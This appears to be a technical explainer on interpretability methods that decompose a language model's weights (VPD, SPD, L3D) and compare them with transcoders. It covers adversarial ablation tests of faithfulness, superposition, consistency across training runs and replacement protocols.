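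On the input (1, 0), the memorising decomposition's error is (r₂ − r₃)²/4. Suppose gradient ascent starts at r₂ = 0.6 and r₃ = 0.4, where the error is 0.01. The gradient is 0.1 for r₂ and −0.1 for r₃, so a step size of 1 moves them to 0.7 and 0.3. The second step moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, and the third to their limits of 1 and 0, where the error is 0.25. If r₂ and r₃ had started out equal, the gradient would have been zero and the search would have stayed at zero error. The error that gradient ascent finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

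The search also chooses the remainder's mask, as it does for any unimportant subcomponent. VPD therefore tests the full range of masked networks, from the original, with every mask at 1, to the one that contains only the important subcomponents.

VPD also keeps a stochastic loss, weighted equally with the adversarial one. Without the stochastic loss, training tends to stall early and might later favor extreme cases over typical ones. SPD's layerwise loss would need 24 forward passes for the language model's 24 matrices. VPD instead picks a random number of matrices at each position in the text and masks only those, so a single pass covers single matrices, all of them and any number in between.

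The network that predicts causal importance has also grown. VPD uses one transformer for all the subcomponents, and the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give imply that it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. The transformer reads the activations at every position, including later ones, so it has access to words that the language model is supposed to predict. If its outputs served directly as masks, they could leak those words. Exact mechanistic faithfulness would prevent this, because the language model's output would be the same whichever subcomponents the transformer selected. If faithfulness is only approximate, some leakage could still occur, which is another reason to care about the size of the error.

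### Sharing masks across a batch

A search that can choose different masks for every token would find failures caused more by coincidences in a particular text than by the decomposition. For evaluation, VPD therefore gives each subcomponent a source that all the texts in a batch share. A choice of masks then counts as harmful only if it damages the model's output on many texts.

This rule does not reduce the error for the memorising decomposition. Removing P₃ while leaving P₁ and P₂ fully on is the worst possible choice on both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so a single set of sources reaches the full error of 0.375. Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to find systematic defects of this kind.

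Starting a new search for every batch would add a lot of computation to training. VPD instead keeps one set of sources throughout training, with separate values for each place in the batch and each position in the text, and updates it three times per step. The texts change from step to step, so the sources can't adapt fully to any one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that this method isn't principled, since training could leave the sources stuck at harmless values and make the loss look better than it should. Their evaluations therefore start from fresh sources and take more search steps.

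### How robust the language model's decomposition is

At the end of training, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.24 with random masks and 0.93 with adversarial ones. The adversarial search may not account for the whole gap, because the random test masks only some of the matrices at a time.

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran longer searches on a batch of 128 texts with 512 tokens each:

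| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of about 8. (This is the cross-entropy of uniform guessing, 10.8, minus the entropy of the original model's predictions, which should be close to its cross-entropy of 2.7.) After 160 steps, the masked model does far worse than uniform guessing because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens. Yet the search changed only the remainder and subcomponents that VPD had labelled unimportant, so by the strict definition, the decomposition is not mechanistically faithful. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that it is "clearly not at all robust" to 160 steps or more.

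At 20 steps, the damage is much milder, and the researchers note with some surprise that text generated under such masks is not entirely nonsensical. The change is still substantial. A KL divergence of 0.83 means that the masked model typically gives a token less than half the probability that the original gives it, averaged over the original's predictions.

They also trained without the adversarial loss, keeping everything else the same. They report that the loss greatly improves the decomposition when the sources are small, meaning that the unimportant subcomponents are almost completely off. This would be expected if random masks seldom reach that region, and it matters in practice because explanations of single inputs use these settings. Without adversarial training, a search could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. With it, the search still finds such masks after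 enough steps, so the loss seems to make harmful masks harder to find without eliminating them.

### Why full robustness would be too strict

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to withstand every possible mask. They base this on theoretical models of superposition in which a network contains more circuits than neurons. Only a few circuits are in use on any input, but the idle ones, which would naturally be called unimportant, each still add a little noise to the result. The noise from different circuits is unrelated, so most of it cancels and the network works well.

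Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each add either +0.001 or −0.001 to an output that should be 1. The typical size of their total is √10,000 × 0.001, or 0.1, which the network can tolerate. Random masks make the total slightly smaller. But a search that removes all the negative contributions and keeps the 5,000 positive ones produces a total of 5, which is five times the correct value.

Keeping the worst case down to 0.1 would allow only about 200 of the circuits to count as unimportant, since 100 positive contributions of 0.001 add up to 0.1. The other 9,800 would have to be included in the explanation of every input, although they do nothing useful there. Strict mechanistic faithfulness would therefore rule out a short, sensible description and require one almost as long as the network.

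Sharing the masks between inputs greatly reduces this problem. If the signs of the noise are unrelated across inputs, masks that keep the positive contributions on one input keep a random mixture on another. The best shared choice for 128 inputs is to keep each circuit whose noise is positive on more than half of them, which reduces the average total from 5 to about 0.35. Defects that work in the same direction on every input, like those of the memorising decomposition, remain as harmful as before.

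This weakens the noise argument as an excuse for the results in the table. The search that reached a KL divergence of 40.2 already used shared sources, so it could not fit its masks to the noise in just one text. Real activations are less random than those in the illustration, so the search may still have exploited noise that happened to be similar across the batch, but a systematic defect would look the same. Bushnaq and colleagues list the lack of robustness as a limitation rather than relying on the noise argument, and they suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

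Another reason the test is stricter than necessary is that VPD masks each rank-one subcomponent separately, even if several belong to one larger component. In the memorising decomposition, P₂ and P₃ add up to [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which is the sensible component for the second slot. If they were grouped, the resulting component could be removed on (1, 0) without error, but a search that scales them independently finds a large error. VPD groups its subcomponents only after training, so training can't account for such cases. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much difference this makes.

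### A practical standard and its cost

If no robustness is too little and full robustness is too much, researchers have to choose a level in between. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer, but suggest starting from the ablations that people would actually perform. For example, someone might want to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter in biological texts, while leaving its behavior on other texts unchanged. This set of subcomponents is very unlikely to be precisely matched to the noise in some unrelated text, and if it were, the edit would go wrong on that text and probably few others.

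They also accept that the idle circuits are slightly involved in the computation. An explanation that omits these circuits is mostly faithful, and they think a much shorter description justifies the loss of accuracy. This seems right for the noise example, where omitting all 10,000 circuits changes the output by only about 0.1. People make the same tradeoff when they use explanations of other complicated systems.

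The practical standard replaces a yes-or-no condition with a measure that has no natural threshold for success. A parameter error of zero always means that the components add up exactly to the network's parameters. A KL divergence of 0.83, however, can't be interpreted without the number of search steps, and it also depends on the step size, the starting point and how the masks are shared. Bushnaq and colleagues advise keeping the number of steps multiplied by the step size at about 2, but this is a rule of thumb for running the search, not a threshold for an acceptable result. They also hope to develop better search methods, which could give the same decomposition a worse score.

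How robust a decomposition needs to be also depends on its purpose. A decomposition that is robust enough for editing emoticons may not be robust enough for checking whether a model contains any mechanism of a certain kind, because the person checking can't list the relevant ablations in advance. Two groups could therefore agree on every measurement of a decomposition but disagree about whether it is adequate.

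One could test the merging of explanations more directly by switching on the union of the important subcomponents from several texts and measuring the error on each text as the number of texts grows. This would show how many explanations can be merged before the error exceeds some tolerance, which is easier to interpret than a number of search steps. Bushnaq and colleagues propose improving the search in a similar way, by concentrating it on sums of subcomponents that are important for other inputs in the batch. They say it is not yet clear whether their decomposition is robust enough to merge explanations in this way.

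They also suggest replacing the nearly binary causal importances with graded ones. A researcher could then choose between a short description with a larger error and a longer one with a smaller error, using the same decomposition. There would still be no set threshold for success, but readers could see how much accuracy a shorter description loses.

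## Whether matching the weights explains the computation

Even if a decomposition sums exactly to the weights and passes the ablation tests in the last section, a researcher might still be unable to explain how the network works. Critics of parameter decomposition have given several reasons, some of which its developers accept.

### Weights that several computations share

In an online discussion of the SPD paper, one reader objected to the faithfulness loss. The reader argued that superposition means a network uses the same weights for several computations, so the components for those computations should add up to more than the network's weights. A method that makes the components add up to exactly the weights would have to distort the components.

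Whether a decomposition counts a shared weight twice depends on how it divides that weight among its parts. Suppose that a layer represents two inputs by the overlapping directions f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and that one neuron should respond to both. Adding a weight vector for each computation gives f₁ + f₂ = (1.6, 0.8). The first computation contributes 1 to the weight of 1.6 and the second contributes 0.6, so parts that contain only these contributions add up to the original weight. If each part contained the whole weight, they would add up to 3.2. The overlap does cause interference, however. When only input 1 is on, the neuron receives 1.6 instead of 1, because the second computation's weights also respond to f₁.

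Bushnaq replied that in the theoretical constructions he works with, the weights of circuits in superposition sum to the weights of the whole network, and that he had been unable to find a general construction in which they don't. He added that activations can represent more variables than they have dimensions, but a network can't contain more circuits than it has weights. Even so, a 768-by-768 matrix has room for 589,824 independent rank-one pieces, although its rank is at most 768. His reply answers the objection for the known constructions, but nobody has proved that trained networks must resemble them.

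A more serious problem is that the sum does nothing to keep different circuits apart. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network that implements 64 circuits in layers of only 21 neurons, with one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share the same starting or target neurons. If eight rank-one pieces all write in the direction u, then

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ + … + uv₈ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₈)ᵀ

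which is a single rank-one piece. It is causally important whenever any of the eight circuits is, so the penalty on causal importance is the same for one merged piece as for eight separate ones. The researchers saw signs of this in some of their actual decompositions. A few subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along the reading direction and the other when they pointed strongly against it.

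VPD therefore has an extra penalty on subcomponents that are often important. If a subcomponent is fully important on s tokens in a batch, its penalty is proportional to s·log₂(1 + s). This formula gives 7,717 for one merged subcomponent that is important on 800 tokens, and a total of 5,327 for eight subcomponents that are important on 100 tokens each, so the penalty makes training favour the separate subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best way to penalise complicated subcomponents.

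### Matrices that stay whole

The same reader also complained about SPD's results on the toy network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons. SPD had split the MLP's first matrix into 100 parts but left the second as one linear map. The reader thought this explained the easy matrix but revealed nothing about the hard one.

The first matrix is easy to reproduce because the 100 inputs arrive along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Such directions are almost certainly linearly independent, so one can read each input without interference from the others. For f₁ and f₂ above, the reading directions are (1, −0.75), which gives 1 on f₁ and 0 on f₂, and (0, 1.25), which does the reverse. Bushnaq pointed out that the network has only 50 neurons, so its circuits must still interfere, but he agreed that 100 rank-one pieces could reproduce the first matrix exactly. He doubted that a trained network would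 learn to read its inputs so precisely when their directions overlap a lot, because the reading directions then have to be longer. In the example they are 25% longer than f₁ and f₂. For 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions they are only about 5% longer, and Bushnaq accepted that such a small overlap is unlikely to matter.

He defended the result for the second matrix. He argued that when a network computes in superposition, it is often best to use the output matrix as one linear map for everything, because a separate read-out for each circuit adds a lot of noise for little benefit. He had assumed the opposite in an earlier construction until Linda Linsefors, later a co-author of the VPD paper, corrected him. If the network applies one linear map, a decomposition should show one. The reader still expected separate pieces for the results of separate computations, and worried that SPD would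 struggle with the output matrix of every MLP in a language model.

VPD's later results do not support that worry. In one MLP output matrix of the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that activate specifically on the first characters of emoticons. Removing two other output subcomponents, one from each of the last two layers, lowers the probability of a closing angle bracket after "< u , v" from 0.547 to 0.046.

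These specialised pieces are also hard to reconcile with Bushnaq's expectation that networks mostly don't build output matrices from separate read-outs. Real networks may differ from the theory, or VPD may divide some linear maps too finely, as SPD did in the toy network when its importance penalty was too large. The ablation shows that the two bracket pieces matter for the prediction, but it cannot show whether the network itself has a division between them.

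### A weaker test than the developers hoped

The toy network was supposed to test whether a method can separate computations in superposition, because it seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. A simple solution would use one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, ignoring a function causes an average squared error of 1/6, so the simple solution's average error over all 100 functions is about 0.083. The trained network's error is about 0.06, which suggested that it used a better algorithm.

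*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traces this advantage to a side effect of the set-up. Stefan Heimersheim, one of the authors of APD, supervised the project. The connection around the MLP passes the inputs through a random matrix and then through its transpose, which do not quite cancel, so a little of every active input leaks into the other outputs. The MLP can lower its error by correcting the leakage. The task is equivalent to training an MLP on

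y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is the matrix that mixes the inputs. Its entries are small, typically about 0.03.

With M set to zero, the trained network did no better than the simple solution. As the strength of M increased from zero, the error at first fell almost linearly. When a network trained with M was trained further without it, the error immediately rose to the level of the simple solution or above, which is evidence against Braun and colleagues' suspicion that the leakage only helped training get started. The neurons' reading and writing directions also lie mostly in a 50-dimensional space that M determines. The evidence that the advantage comes from M is strong, but the project did not fully work out the network's algorithm, so the "probably" in its title is appropriate. Bushnaq agreed that the network was not as good a test as the developers had hoped.

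APD and SPD may still have decomposed this network accurately, but their decompositions are poor evidence that either method can separate computations in superposition. They also show that components can sum to the right weights without making clear everything those weights do. The components added up to the MLP's weights almost exactly, so they included whatever weights correct the leakage. But the researchers who studied those components described them as 100 ReLU functions, and only experiments with a different training task showed what else the weights were doing.

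### The same attention with different weights

Attention layers show how arbitrary some weights can be. An attention head compares two positions by taking the dot product of a query W_Q x and a key W_K x′, where x and x′ are the activations at those positions:

(W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K x′) = xᵀW_QᵀW_K x′

The score depends only on the product W_QᵀW_K. For any invertible matrix A, one can replace W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with A⁻ᵀW_K, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose, without changing the score. The new product is W_QᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀW_K, and AᵀA⁻ᵀ cancels. For example, one can double one matrix and halve the other. Each head in VPD's language model has 128 dimensions, so A would have 16,384 free numbers.

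The model's rotary position encoding removes most of this freedom. It groups the dimensions of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the position in the text. The score then depends on W_QᵀRW_K, where R is a rotation determined by the distance between the two positions. The A's now cancel only if AR = RA for every such R. If each of the 64 pairs rotates at its own speed, A can only rotate and rescale each pair, which leaves 128 free numbers per head. A head's value and output matrices have a similar freedom, and all 16,384 numbers remain free there because no rotation comes between them.

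An exact sum stays exact after a change of coordinates. If the components add up to W_Q, then multiplying each by A gives components that add up to AW_Q. The new components still have rank one and the same reading directions. If the key components change to match, scaling down the new components has the same effect on the scores as scaling down the originals, so tests of mechanistic faithfulness give the same results in either set of coordinates.

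Rescaling the query and key weights can change the size of a nonzero weight error without changing its effect on their product. In a head with a single dimension, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3, the product is 6. If the query components add up to only 1.9, the product becomes 5.7 and the squared weight error is 0.01. Multiplying everything on the query side by 10 and dividing everything on the key side by 10 leaves both products unchanged, so the error is exactly as harmful as before. But the query components now add up to 19 instead of 20, and the squared weight error is 1, a hundred times larger.

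In practice, training partly determines the coordinates. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their language model with weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. If two weights have to multiply to 6, the sum of their squares is smallest when both are about 2.45, so weight decay favours balanced pairs over lopsided ones. This makes the weight error less arbitrary within one model, but doesn't provide a common unit for comparing models. Measuring the error of W_QᵀRW_K, which no choice of A affects, would be a sensible alternative, but it wouldn't require the weights themselves to match.

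### Parts that add up but don't act separately

The effects of components need not add up, even though their weights do. Suppose two components supply 1 and −1 to the same ReLU neuron. Together they produce ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, but the neuron's responses to each of them alone add up to ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1. With GELU, the nonlinearity in VPD's language model, the two results are 0 and 0.68.

Mechanistic faithfulness doesn't solve this problem. It holds in the example if the component that supplies −1 is important and the one that supplies 1 is not, because the neuron stays at zero however much of the unimportant component remains. An explanation that lists only the important component would then leave out the component it cancels. Without that omitted component, the neuron would be at zero whether or not the important component was present.

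Bushnaq and colleagues say that a full explanation would be a computational graph, an algorithm essentially equivalent to the network's own. Their attribution graphs fall short because they don't show how one subcomponent's value depends on another's. The researchers expect this dependence to be simple for the query, key and value matrices and the first matrix of each MLP, which receive the outputs of earlier subcomponents after only addition and rescaling. The attention output matrix and the MLP's second matrix are harder because they come after attention and the neurons, respectively. A subcomponent of the MLP's second matrix combines the values of many neurons, and each of those values could depend on every subcomponent of the first matrix.

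Even a subcomponent that only rescales the activations can affect all the others. In the angle-bracket example, ablating every output subcomponent but one in the last attention layer of the attribution graph lowers the bracket's probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. Ablating the one that remained essentially destroys the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations. If so, any explanation of the prediction must include it, even though it carries little information about brackets.

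Most interactions may be simple. If an MLP contains one circuit that looks up which city the Eiffel Tower is in and another that adds months, interactions between the two would produce wrong answers, so training should prevent them. Bushnaq and colleagues also suspect that few subcomponents would be removable if many of them interacted. If they are right, mechanistic faithfulness would also make a decomposition easier to understand, but they call this idea speculative.

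The researchers made a first attempt to measure the interactions in the first matrix of each MLP. For every pair of subcomponents, they multiplied the overlap in the neurons the two write to by the overlap in the tokens on which they are important and strongly active. They scaled the result so that each subcomponent scores 1 with itself. In layer 0, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high scores were between subcomponents of the same larger component, or involved a small group of subcomponents that overlapped with nearly all the others. Layer 1 had an especially large number of high scores, which the researchers take as a possible sign that VPD decomposed it badly.

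They call this measure crude. One weakness is that it ignores signs, so a pair of subcomponents that supplies 1 and −1 to a ReLU neuron gets the same score as a pair that supplies 1 and 1. But ReLU(1 + 1) equals ReLU(1) + ReLU(1), so the second pair doesn't interact. A high score therefore means only that two subcomponents could interact. Low scores are more informative about single pairs, though many weak interactions could still matter together. The measure also doesn't show whether an interaction changes the model's output.

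Attention scores are a more encouraging case. Splitting the query and key matrices into subcomponents turns the score into a sum with one term for each pair of query and key subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent that is active on some copula verbs (such as "is") and interacts with two specific key subcomponents. One of these pairs detects the word "it" in combination with such a verb. The decomposition thus provides a formula for a step of the computation, although the model still uses another nonlinear function to turn the scores into attention.

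### Whether different runs find the same parts

If matching the weights revealed a network's mechanisms, one would expect repeated runs to find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five random seeds, which determine the starting values, and kept everything else the same. They matched each object from one run with the most similar object from another and averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for transcoders:

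| Objects compared | Average similarity of the best matches |
|---|---|
| VPD writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD reading directions | 0.52 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD components, after grouping | 0.32 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained to match activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained to match activations | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained to match the output | 0.44 |
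| Cross-layer transcoders trained to match the output | 0.35 |

The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions, so whole subcomponents match less well than either direction alone. The average of 0.28 is far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents, but it corresponds to an angle of 74 degrees. The same average could result if about a quarter of the subcomponents reappear exactly and the rest not at all, or if all of them reappear in a very distorted form.

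Some differences between runs are harmless. If two rank-one subcomponents are always active together, any other two with the same sum would work equally well, and grouping the subcomponents into larger components should remove the difference. But grouping only raised the similarity to 0.32. Either the larger components also differ between runs, or the grouping method doesn't find them. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune this method carefully. It also groups subcomponents only if they are important at the same position in a text, but the query and key sides of one mechanism may work at different positions.

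The transcoders that match activations are clearly more consistent between runs, but they could still be wrong. In Olah's example, a transcoder learned an extra feature for an input that appeared often in the data, and repeated runs might well learn the same false feature. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how important these figures are. They think a network may have a space of equally good decompositions, and that mechanistic faithfulness matters more than agreement between runs.

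This position is reasonable, but if many different sets of components do equally well on the tests, the tests can't identify one of them as *the* network's mechanisms. A researcher who explains a behaviour with the subcomponents from one run also can't assume that another run would lead to the same explanation. Comparing the explanations would be more informative than comparing directions, because two runs could divide the weights differently and still lead to the same explanation of how the model closes a bracket.

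### Reconstructing gradients instead of weights

Brianna Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed a different target in 2025 with Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, or L3D. It also looks for directions in weight space, only a few of which are active on any input. But as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* explains, L3D reconstructs the gradients of a divergence on individual inputs and not the weights. The divergence has to be from some other output, because the network's divergence from its own output is at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is zero too. If g(x) is the gradient on input x and v_c are the learned directions, the aim is

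g(x) ≈ Σ_c a_c(x)v_c

where only the top k coefficients a_c(x) are nonzero. The directions need not have rank one. L3D represents them with Tucker decompositions, a way of factorising tables of numbers that allows higher ranks.

For example, suppose a single linear layer computes Wx and the divergence is half the squared distance from a reference output r. The gradient with respect to W is then (Wx − r)xᵀ, which is zero for weights that act only on directions where the activations are always zero. L3D can therefore ignore numbers that training left arbitrary. Parameter faithfulness requires a decomposition to reproduce them, including the 45,000 such numbers in the first matrix of the toy network with 1,000 activations.

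In exchange, L3D loses the guarantee that nothing is missing. Suppose the layer has a single weight w and x is 1, so the gradient is w − r. If r is 0, the gradient points in the same direction whether w is 3 or 300. The learned directions describe which changes to the weights affect the output, but they don't sum to the network's weights, and there is no remainder to show what they leave out.

Gradients also describe only small changes. Like APD's attributions, they can miss a component that keeps a neuron switched off, which an ablation test would detect.

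L3D's objective would not exclude memorisation either. In the earlier identity-layer example, with only the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the data, four directions are enough to reconstruct every gradient. Each input has one direction per output slot, which reads exactly that input, so only two directions are active at a time. Directions that read each input slot separately also need two for (1, 0), but four for (1, 1). The sparser solution is the one tied to the training examples, as it was for APD. Reconstructing gradients instead of weights therefore does not remove the need to test components in combination.

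The two targets may be more useful together. Bushnaq and colleagues propose projecting the gradient from a training step onto VPD's subcomponents. This could show which existing subcomponents the step strengthens, weakens or changes. It could also show how much of the step lies outside all of them and so might be the start of something new.

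## Weight-based and activation-based decompositions compared on one language model

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the language model they decomposed with VPD. Readers can therefore compare weight-based and activation-based decompositions on the same network with the same measure of error, which the figures in earlier sections did not allow.

### What VPD found in the model

The four-layer model learned to predict text from the Pile, a large public dataset. Of VPD's 9,972 live subcomponents, 205 have a causal importance above zero at an average token. That is 2.1%, or between eight and nine per matrix. The layers differ a lot:

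| Layer | Alive subcomponents | In use per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

Layer 1 has by far the fewest. The researchers suspected that this layer was poorly decomposed because it had many potential interactions, so the low number may not mean that the layer does less.

### The loss with different masks

The original model has a cross-entropy of 2.71, and leaving out only the remainder raises it to 2.72. Scaling down the unimportant subcomponents as well costs more:

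| Mask of each subcomponent | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random, between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| 1 if its importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if its importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| 1 if its importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The figure of 2.94 is the most relevant to explanations of single inputs, because it was measured with only the 205 or so subcomponents that VPD identifies as important. With these masks, the model typically gives the correct next token about four fifths of its original probability. Using the importances as masks is harsher, since it sets every subcomponent to the lowest strength that VPD allows. The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 go below that limit by completely removing some subcomponents that VPD treats as only partly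 removable. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, so subcomponents with very low importance contribute little.

Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training on these losses makes near-perfect scores trivial to achieve. A decomposition trained this way has to get only one combination of subcomponents right for each input, so the memorising decomposition would have zero error.

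The network that predicts the importances could also leak the model's prediction through the masks it chooses, because it reads activations from every layer, including the last. Random and adversarial masks make this much harder, because the output has to be preserved under many masks that the importance network did not choose. VPD trains only on random and adversarial masks, so the 11.8% and 9.4% are better evidence than higher scores from a method trained to produce them.

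### Transcoders with their usual training

Bushnaq and colleagues first trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (PLTs and CLTs) in the usual way, to match each MLP's output activations. The transcoders had dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 features, with an average of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active. They used BatchTopK, which selects features across a whole batch, much as APD selects components. The researchers then replaced all four MLPs with the transcoders at once and measured how much the cross-entropy loss increased.

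Lower degradation is only impressive if a method does not use more parts to achieve it, and the parts are hard to compare. A CLT feature can write to several MLP outputs, while a VPD subcomponent belongs to only one of an MLP's two matrices. The researchers therefore counted in three ways. Suppose, for illustration, that each method has 16 active parts in every layer or matrix:

| What is counted | PLT | CLT | VPD |
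|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts per layer (PLT, CLT) or matrix (VPD) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Active parts behind each MLP's output, on average | 16 | 40 | 32 |
| Numbers in all active parts of the four MLPs | 98,304 | 172,032 | 491,520 |

The last row follows from the sizes of the directions. A PLT feature has 768 numbers for reading and 768 for writing. A VPD subcomponent has 768 on one side and 3,072 on the other, because it connects the activations to the MLP's 3,072 neurons. Each subcomponent therefore contains 2.5 times as many numbers as a PLT feature, and VPD needs two sets of subcomponents per MLP.

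VPD had lower degradation at a given sparsity under all three ways of counting. The result for the count of numbers is the most impressive, since that count puts VPD at a large disadvantage.

The training objectives explain at least part of this result. VPD is trained to reproduce the model's output, which is what the test measures, whereas these transcoders also use capacity on activations that hardly affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this arguably makes the comparison unfair, and they ran a second one in which the transcoders were also trained on the output.

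### Three ways to insert the replacements

When a network contains several replacements at once, the protocol determines what input each one receives. The clean-input protocol gives every replacement the activations of the original model. In the error-propagating protocol, each replacement receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier replacements. The single-layer protocol replaces only one MLP at a time.

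A small example shows why this matters. In a transformer, each MLP adds its output to a running total that passes through all the layers. Suppose that there are two MLPs and each adds a copy of its input, so that an input of 1 becomes 2 and then 4. The replacement for the first MLP adds only 0.5 times its input, while the replacement for the second adds 1.25 times its input:

| Protocol | Calculation | Output (correct: 4) |
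|---|---|---|
| Clean-input | 1 + 0.5 + 1.25 × 2 | 4 |
| Error-propagating | 1 + 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 | 3.375 |
| Single-layer, replacing the first MLP | 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 | 3 |
| Single-layer, replacing the second MLP | 1 + 1 + 1.25 × 2 | 4.5 |

Neither replacement matches its original MLP, but their errors cancel exactly under the clean-input protocol, so training on the output under that protocol would not correct them. Replacements that matched their MLPs exactly would give 4 in every row, so large differences between protocols are a sign that the replacements are compensating for each other's errors.

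Bushnaq and colleagues trained separate transcoders under each protocol, always with the KL divergence of the output as the loss, and tested them under all three. For PLTs and VPD they report the following degradation:

| Method | Clean-input test | Error-propagating test |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| PLTs trained with propagating errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
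| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A rise of 0.18 means the correct token typically keeps 84% of its original probability. It keeps 66% at a rise of 0.42 and 3% at 3.5. CLTs showed the same pattern as PLTs.

VPD's advantage over transcoders disappears when both train on the output and the test matches the transcoders' training. With an average of 16 active features, clean-input PLTs reached 0.23, while VPD reached 0.42. But no transcoder trained this way did well under the other protocol, whereas VPD did about equally well under all protocols. The PLTs trained one layer at a time were the most robust transcoders, reaching 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single MLP and 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four.

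The transcoder results are a better comparison for VPD's recovered compute than the GPT-4 figure because they come from the same model. The transcoders' degradation of 0.18 corresponds to a cross-entropy of 2.89. According to the masking table, this would correspond to recovering between 11.8% and 26.9% of the training compute. That is at least as good as VPD with only its important subcomponents, although the transcoders replace only the MLPs and receive clean inputs.

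### What makes VPD more stable

Bushnaq and colleagues give two reasons for VPD's stability. Its training masks a new random selection of matrices at each step, so it covers situations that resemble all three protocols. Its subcomponents are also pieces of the original weights and work with the original nonlinearities, so a masked network is part of the original computation rather than a new function that imitates it. They regard VPD's higher loss in the matched tests as an expected consequence of not learning to compensate.

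The experiment does not distinguish between these reasons. If the variety in training is responsible, transcoders trained on a mixture of protocols might be just as stable, and the stability would not be an argument for decomposing weights. Each end-to-end transcoder in the experiment was trained under only one protocol. The protocol tests also left out transcoders with the usual training, which have less opportunity to compensate because they must match each MLP's output. They did not include the compromise tried earlier on GPT-2 either, which matches both the output and the later activations.

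VPD does have an advantage in how interpretable its parts are. On the intruder score, which measures how often a language model finds the odd one out among several texts, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as the features of transcoders with the usual training, and better than those of end-to-end transcoders. VPD's score was much lower when importances below 0.1 were counted. Ignoring them seems acceptable, since removing the subcomponents with importances that low barely changes the loss.

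None of the transcoders tested did well on every measure. Those with the most coherent features reproduced the output less well than VPD, and those that reproduced it better had less coherent features and failed outside their own protocol. This is a more convincing argument for VPD than its win under standard training, but it depends on how good the baselines were.

### An unexplained gap in VPD's figures

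VPD's results in the protocol tests do not fit its results in the masking table. In the masking table, keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero in all 24 matrices raises the loss by 0.23, from 2.71 to 2.94. In the protocol tests, doing the same in the MLPs alone, which contain eight of the matrices, raises it by between 0.32 and 0.42. One would expect changing fewer matrices to raise the loss less. Different thresholds cannot explain the discrepancy, because even the worst row of the masking table is only 0.31 above the original loss. Bushnaq and colleagues do not explain it in their discussion of the protocols.

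Errors in the MLPs and the attention layers might partly cancel when both are masked. VPD would then have a milder form of the problem that the researchers found in end-to-end transcoders. This cancellation would also be a failure of mechanistic faithfulness, because restoring the unimportant parts of the attention layers should not make the output worse.

But cancellation is probably not the whole explanation. VPD's degradation was also at least 0.32 under the single-layer protocol, so for cancellation to explain everything, masking a single MLP would have to do more harm on average than masking the entire model. A difference in the measurements seems more likely. For example, the two tests may have used different texts or calculated the masks differently. Goodfire has published the training logs for VPD and the transcoders, which may help identify the cause.

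The gap affects the ranking because, if the true figure for the MLPs were 0.23 or lower, VPD would beat the best PLTs in the error-propagating test and at least equal the clean-input PLTs with 16 active features. Until someone resolves the gap, differences of one or two tenths between VPD and the transcoders are weak evidence that either is better.

### Feature splitting

To see whether VPD splits features as transcoders do, Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number of alive subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. (These counts are lower than the 9,972 above, perhaps because they cover only the MLPs or use a different threshold.) Nearly all transcoder features were alive at both dictionary sizes, so the number of alive features grew roughly eightfold with the dictionary.

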